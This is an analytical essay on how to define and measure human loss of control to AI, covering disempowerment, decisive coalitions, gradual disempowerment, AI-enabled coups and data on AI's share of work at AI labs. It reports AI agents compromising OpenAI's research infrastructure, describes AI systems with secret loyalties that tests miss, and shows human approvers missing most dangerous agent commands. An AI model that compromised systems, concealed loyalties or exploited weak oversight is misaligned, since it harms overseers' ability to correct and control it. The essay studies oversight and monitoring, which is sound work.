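- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Bales starts from Dahl's idea of getting people to do what they otherwise would not, and adds the condition of illegitimacy. A basketball coach who directs the players with their consent, and for their benefit, has power over them without disempowering them.
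- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could suffer one of these losses without the others. They could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated if they lived comfortably while AI systems decided every important public question. A human dictator who decided those questions would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be deciding. But nearly everyone else would have lost their influence, which would be a great loss of control for them under Chin and colleagues' approach.

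The three losses differ in kind, but Bales sets no threshold for any of them. Humanity is disenfranchised "to the extent that" humans lack influence, and none of the definitions requires the loss to be permanent. Bales describes how a partial loss could lead to a final one. Many important decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives. If AI systems without that concern made them instead, extinction would become more likely. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and considers the case for expecting such systems speculative.

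The economic scale could be misleading for an event that left people permanently disenfranchised but comfortable. If the economy kept growing, the estimated damage might be close to zero, and the event would be graded as a deviation. The written criteria support grading it as an existential catastrophe, which Stix and colleagues describe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future absolutely. They left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. That was reasonable for a study that needed cost estimates, but it excluded the cases in which cost is the least accurate measure of what people have lost.

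### Whether humanity can have control

People who fear a permanent loss of control usually mean a loss for humanity as a whole, which assumes that humanity had some control to begin with. Chin and colleagues count humanity as an actor whose goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions, though they accept that it has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. They cite the response to the thinning ozone layer as an example of humanity's control loop at work.

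That was a real case of control, but naming the scientists, governments and companies involved describes it fully. Those governments also wrote their goal into a treaty. For most large changes nobody stated a goal, so there is nothing to check the result against.

The threshold view can apply even if humanity is not an actor and so cannot lose control in Chin and colleagues' sense. Its proponents can ask whether any group of people, however large, could still change the outcome. Lee's claim that people never controlled technology therefore does not settle whether control can be lost.

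Suppose three governments together can shut down an AI system. If any two are enough, four of the eight possible coalitions (counting the empty one) are decisive. If the system spreads until all three must act, only one coalition is decisive, and if it spreads further, none is. The share of decisive coalitions (Coleman's index) falls from 50% to 12.5% and then to zero. The first fall is three times as large as the second, but only the second leaves people unable to stop the system.

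This test fits Bales's idea of disenfranchisement, which depends on whether humans have influence, not on whether humanity has goals. The test's weakness is that a coalition may be decisive in theory but unable to act in practice. If the three governments would never agree, they cannot stop the system, even though their joint action would be enough. Anyone using the test must therefore decide how likely agreement has to be before the coalition counts, which brings back a question of degree.

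### Points of no return

On the graded view, an irreversible loss is simply one with the greatest possible persistence. To see what this leaves out, let r be the chance of regaining control in any one year, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of regaining control within T years is then

1 − (1 − r)ᵀ.

| Chance of recovery each year | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
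| 10% | 99.5% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 39% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 0.1% yearly chance of recovery is only slightly better than no chance over 50 years, but it makes recovery certain over an unlimited future. Whether irreversibility looks like one more step on a scale or a separate category therefore depends partly on how far ahead one looks.

In practice the chance of recovery would not stay constant, because an actor that loses control may also lose the means of regaining it. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish failures that die down from failures that grow. Suppose that an institution's control runs from 0 to 100, with a tipping point at 40, and that its distance from the tipping point grows by half each year. An institution that starts at 42 rises to 43, then 44.5, and eventually reaches 100. One that starts at 38 falls to 37, then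 35.5, and eventually reaches 0. Control varies by degree in this example, and the two institutions start only four points apart, but only the first can recover without outside help.

Several real cases have had a point of no return. Each ruptured compartment made the Titanic's position worse, and the fifth made it hopeless. A president can cancel a nuclear strike until the missiles leave, but nobody can recall them afterwards. The spread of farming also passed a point of no return, though nobody living through it could have named the year. A group of 50 foragers that planted a few crops could have gone back to foraging the next year. Once the group had grown to 1,000 people on the same land, most of them would have starved if they had tried.

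Irreversibility also depends on the actor and the goal. A truck driver's death is irreversible for the driver, but the company can hire someone else. Small irreversible losses happen every day, so irreversibility alone does not make a loss exceptional. It is not always bad either, since the people who eradicated smallpox hoped the result would be permanent. Extinction differs from other irreversible losses because nobody would remain to set new goals. After permanent disenfranchisement, people could still set goals for their own lives but could not influence the direction of civilisation.

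The evidence therefore suggests that control varies by degree but can pass points of no return. Someone who prefers the graded view could accept this and still object to reserving the term "loss of control" for the final stage. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to tell when it happened. If nobody can locate the threshold in advance, overseers have to rely on what they can observe, such as how often a model ignores instructions and how long its developer takes to notice. Limiting the term to irrecoverable cases would leave out most of the events they could learn from.

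Someone who prefers the threshold view would reply that people can make up for a temporary loss of control later, but not for a permanent one, so the two shouldn't be compared on one scale. On this view, not knowing where the threshold lies is a reason to stay well away from it. The two sides would then disagree about how much to give up for that safety. Delaying a useful AI system for ten years would definitely leave people alive now worse off, while a small reduction in the chance of permanent disenfranchisement would mostly benefit people born much later.

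## Present arrangements as a baseline for judging AI

The claim that AI is taking control away from people needs a baseline. Writers on AI use at least four, often without saying which: an ideal in which people control everything important, the distribution of control today, the distribution that would probably have arisen without advanced AI, and the minimum control people must keep to be able to reverse course.

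Suppose a government agency handles 100,000 disability benefit claims a year. Caseworkers decide 70% of them, and software that applies fixed rules decides the rest. The agency plans to buy an AI system, and caseworkers will then decide 40%. Without the AI system, the agency would have cut staff anyway and relied more on fixed rules, and caseworkers would have decided 35%. Under the plan, the agency will keep 80 experienced caseworkers. It would need at least 50 to train new staff and take back all the decisions within a year.

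| Baseline | Point of comparison | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | People decide 100% of claims | A loss of 60 percentage points |
| Today's distribution | People decide 70% | A loss of 30 points |
| Likely future without advanced AI | People decide 35% | A gain of 5 points |
| Reversible minimum | 50 experienced caseworkers | Acceptable |

Real agencies have never matched the ideal, and today's distribution of control already includes automated decisions, some of them terrible. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any human review. The state later rechecked about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. The system used ordinary rules, not modern AI.

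Today's distribution of control is the easiest baseline to measure, but a simple before-and-after comparison can make AI seem responsible for changes it did not cause. For example, V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the US president fell by a third in 2025, when many organisations were adopting AI, but ordinary politics is a much more likely explanation.

Comparing the result with the likely future without AI avoids blaming AI for changes that would have happened anyway, but it requires an estimate of that future. If caseworkers' share of decisions fell by 30 points at agencies that bought AI systems and by 35 points at similar agencies that did not, AI probably made the fall about 5 points smaller. This kind of comparison won't be possible for changes that affect every country at once. The Montreal Protocol was unusual because chemists could model what would have happened to the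 ozone layer without it, and nobody has a comparably good model of institutions.

The reversible minimum fits the view that control has a threshold. It requires people to keep a minimum ability to take decisions back, however many claims they decide themselves. The plan would fail if the agency's 80 caseworkers had all joined after the AI system arrived and had never handled a difficult claim, even though people would still decide 40% of claims. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes a different minimum for democracies, under which every decision made with AI must remain under an identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest.

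The share of claims that people decide is also only a rough guide to control, because the AI system can give some actors more control and others less. A minister who wants claims handled consistently might gain control, because caseworkers sometimes depart from policy. But a claimant would lose some control if they could no longer find anyone with the power to correct a mistake.

### Counting human and AI coalitions

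*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes a more general way to measure changes from any baseline. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many members of those minimal coalitions are human. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same mathematics to design ways for groups of people to control AI systems together.

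A committee of five that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each group of three members. If AI systems take over some of the seats, there are still ten coalitions, but some or all of them include an AI.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
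| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose AI members replace people one at a time on a five-member committee that decides by majority. The number of three-person, all-human coalitions falls fastest at first, when the loss matters least, and more slowly just before people lose their majority. The first AI member removes six of the ten coalitions, but the four remaining people can still outvote it. The third removes only one, but from then on people cannot pass anything without an AI member's vote, while the AI members can pass anything on their own.

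The count also needs to include the power to block. Suppose the committee requires four votes out of five and has two AI members. The three human members cannot pass a proposal alone, so there is no all-human decisive coalition. But any two of them can block a proposal, so the AI members cannot pass anything by themselves. A measure that recorded only the loss of all-human coalitions would give the same result for this committee as for one with a majority of AI members.

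Counting seats also does not show whether members act independently. Each member of the five-seat committee, person or AI system, has an absolute Banzhaf index of 6/16, or 0.375. If the two AI members are copies of the same model and always vote together, their joint index is 0.75 and each of the three people's falls to 0.25, but the list of minimal coalitions in the table would not change. If the AI members vote as their owner instructs, the owner is the relevant actor, like the founder at the top of a chain of shareholdings.

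#### Three routes of erosion

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency.

- **Human disenfranchisement** means that fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee shrinks from five people to three because software has taken over part of its work, two votes are enough, and the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. They are still entirely human. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for something broader, the loss of human influence over civilisation.
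- **AI enfranchisement** means that AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table.
- **AI agenda control** means that AI systems affect which options people get to consider.

The three metrics can easily miss agenda control. Suppose the committee has five human members and is hiring a director. An AI system reads 12 applications and forwards three to the members. The committee still has ten minimal decisive coalitions, all human, and every member has the same voting power as before. Yet four of the five members might have preferred an applicant whom the system left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes, because people would not know which options were missing.

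One solution is to model the whole procedure instead of just the final vote. If nobody can restore a rejected application, no group of people can appoint that applicant, and appointing anyone requires the AI system and at least three members, which makes the system a veto player. If any three members can call back any application, they regain the formal authority to appoint anyone, though they will probably use it only if they know what is in the rejected pile. The result therefore depends on where the researcher thinks the decision begins, a problem Bachrach and Baratz raised about New Haven.

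#### The end state

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of agency ends with one minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Three AI members that always vote together and can settle everything are such a coalition. But a human dictator who can settle everything also meets this condition, as a coalition of one, with or without AI. A committee of five people that decides everything unanimously meets it too, because its only decisive coalition is the full membership. That committee does not end human agency, so the formal condition has to be read together with who is in the coalition.

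Boudreaux describes a narrower end state, in which AI systems are in control and would have to choose to give power back. People might by then lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These reasons to expect the end state to last come from arguments about institutions, not from counting coalitions, which cannot show whether anyone has kept the relevant skills.

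RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate will be hard to interpret, because officials who accept 99% of recommendations may have a very good system or may have stopped checking. An audit could include some recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the officials catch.

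### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, centers on the idea that even an all-human committee might stop serving most people if it no longer needed them. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, even if no AI system is trying to gain power.

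Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area would spread to others. For example, companies with few employees could spend their profits lobbying for favorable laws, and a government that taxed those companies instead of wages would have less reason to refuse. People could lose influence over all their institutions without anyone choosing that outcome, much as foragers lost their land to farmers.

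States that rely on oil revenue are a partial test of this mechanism, because they need less from taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive some fall in the state's need for its citizens. But even oil states need soldiers and administrators, so they cannot show what would happen if a state no longer needed its citizens.

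For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring measures such as AI's share of national output (separate from the shares of labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI influences, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For government, their measures include AI's role in policymaking and security, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. AI's influence on corporate decisions and its unsupervised spending come closest to measuring control. Legal complexity is a poor measure by itself, since few people could understand a whole tax code before AI existed.

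#### Objections

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could tax them heavily. AI might produce most culture, but people with money would still decide what to pay for.

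The objection about capital is valid but limited, because ownership is very unequal. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. If all income came from capital and nobody redistributed it, most people would lose nearly everything, even though humans as a group would lose nothing. According to the notes, this points to a strong concentration of economic power.

The notes also give reasons to doubt that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves be disempowered. There are only a few dozen of them, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. The notes include a guess that a scenario in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe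 from misaligned AI.

That guess depends on alignment, which developers do not claim to have solved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, while keeping them aligned. According to the notes, the danger is more plausible if alignment is only moderately good. They describe a scenario in which about 20 frontier developers compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. More careful people have to use misaligned AI too, to keep their share of the economy, but they tend to deploy less of it and start fewer AI companies, so they become a shrinking minority.

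A further objection is that handing decisions to AI can be good. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI system might get them more of what they want. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so delegating to such a system could increase people's control. It would still reduce the number of all-human coalitions, so the two measures give conflicting results. In most of life, making decisions oneself seems to matter less than getting good results, though perhaps not in making laws.

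Another argument in the notes is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, with help from better AI. That is reasonable only if they keep the ability to respond. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which people who rely on very accurate AI put less effort into learning, which erodes a community's shared general knowledge. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can push that knowledge past a tipping point. This result is theoretical and does not come from data on real communities. If something like it is true, fewer people may be able to act by the time the evidence is clear.

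### Leaders who no longer need followers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar idea to people who seek power deliberately. They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people. For example, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander in chief. Under pressure from a foreign rival, the army might deploy them without settling how they should respond to illegal orders.

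Events in South Korea in December 2024 show how much a leader's need for cooperation can matter. On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building. The troops did not do it, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The president's plan could not work without the soldiers, even though they had no formal veto over it.

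A simple calculation shows how automation could remove this check. Suppose a coup needs ten military units to obey, and each obeys with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

If the leader replaces eight of the units with machines that always obey, the chance that every unit obeys rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real units are not independent, because they watch one another and hesitation by one can spread. That probably makes human armies less predictable than the formula suggests, but replacing units with obedient machines would still make full obedience more likely.

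Forethought lists two further dangers. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that tests fail to detect, or a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy. All three dangers require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and all but the last also require governments or armies to deploy it. But military AI that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger check than soldiers, who sometimes obey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train systems to follow the law, governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and rules to stop any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

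A successful coup of this kind would give its leader more control and leave almost everyone else with less. If the baseline is whether any human is in charge, as in Bales's idea of disenfranchisement, nothing has been lost, but if it is each group's share of control, the loss is enormous. *Human empowerment in an AI society* takes the second approach and counts people forcing their will on others as a cause of disempowerment, alongside cultural drift and humanity's loss of its ability to steer. For most people, whether they are ruled by a human or an AI system might matter less than whether they could remove that ruler.

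### Work done by AI and decisions made by it

AI developers publish more figures on their own use of AI than most organisations do, but the best-known ones are about work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% by April 2026, with human developers reviewing the code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the figure "meaningless" because AI now affects every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

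In September 2026, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Staff had handed the other 11.9% entirely to an AI agent, up from 7.5% in April. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report that gives these figures, adds that a person checks every change before release and that people still choose the research directions and design the experiments.

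Two months of data are not enough to forecast from. If the fully delegated share kept rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, it would reach half in early 2030, but if it kept growing by the same proportion, it would reach half around the end of 2027. Code changes also differ in importance, yet correcting a chart label and altering a safety test each count as one change.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research without significantly speeding up the whole process. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI's role in improving its successors for recent gains, but also said that Google would keep human oversight. The two accounts disagree about how much AI is speeding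 up research, but neither suggests that AI systems choose the laboratory's goals.

At OpenAI, AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day worked by a member of the research organisation, so people supplied about a quarter of the hours. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. They also stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output, but this measure could understate their influence on decisions. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and recommending that an experiment be stopped takes very few of them.

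Events at OpenAI show people making consequential decisions about AI, but also the limits of what those decisions achieved. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it further restricted Astra, its most capable model, because it might pose a cybersecurity danger. The computing power used for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's managers controlled where Astra ran, but the restrictions hardly reduced the total computing power in use.

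Human approval does not always mean that a person made the decision. The newsletter AI For Humans reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 testers approved or rejected commands from a coding agent. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for an automated check. A company that recorded human approval for every command could truthfully report that people had authorised everything, even if they had missed most of the dangerous ones.

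Comparable figures for governments and armed forces are scarce. Official inventories mostly list AI systems. The 2024 US federal inventory, for example, had more than 1,700 entries, but an entry might be a tool that summarises emails or one that helps decide whom to investigate. The total does not show how many decisions AI influenced or how often officials disagreed with it.

The most detailed claims about military decisions come from journalists. In April 2024 the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as targets and that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each one. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.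 If the report is accurate, the officers kept formal authority over each strike while the system largely determined whom they considered. Tracking how long officials spend on a decision, as Boudreaux proposes, would help expose such cases.

### Low baselines and impossible ones

Measuring AI against present arrangements does not mean approving of them, but it could excuse further losses on the grounds that most people have little control to lose. V-Dem estimates that 74% of people live in autocracies, and even in the United States the public falls well short of control over policy. But a small amount of influence can still be valuable, and people with less of it have less room to lose any.

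The baseline can also shift over time. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed in 1995 that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so they underestimated the long decline. People could underestimate a loss of control in the same way. If they lose 5% of their remaining influence each year and each annual review compares the result only with the year before, every review will show a 5% loss, even though the total loss after 20 years will be 64%. A baseline therefore needs a fixed date. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend tracking the make-up of decisive coalitions over time, because individual changes may not look catastrophic.

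They also suggest minimum levels of human participation for elections, military decisions and critical infrastructure. Such minimums protect people even where they have little control now. The United States and China set one for a single kind of decision when they stated that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, someone who approves everything can easily satisfy a rule that a person must be present.

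Judging AI against an idealised picture of present institutions is misleading because it makes every delegation look like a loss of control. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that AI systems as currently designed weaken expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people, so that using them in an institution "immediately gives that institution a half-life." Some uses probably do have this effect. But the claim covers both a court that lets a model write its judgments and one that uses a model to transcribe hearings, and only the first has given up much control.

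Anthropic's study of coding commands is a harder case. According to AI For Humans, Anthropic's coding tool stopped asking for permission at every step by default from 14 August and relied on an automated check instead. In the study, users missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while the check missed 11%. The change therefore let users who wanted to avoid damage do so more reliably, although they lost control compared with an ideal of attentive human approval. Anthropic sells the tool, and the figures leave out how many harmless commands the check blocked, but keeping the old approval step would still have preserved a form of control that hardly worked.

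Whether such a change is safe to keep depends partly on whether users can undo it. They can turn the permission requests back on, but the requests won't help much if users have forgotten how to read the commands. The US Naval Academy had a similar problem after it stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The benefits agency could similarly have its caseworkers decide a random sample of claims each month without seeing the AI system's answer. That would keep them in practice and show how often they and the system disagreed.
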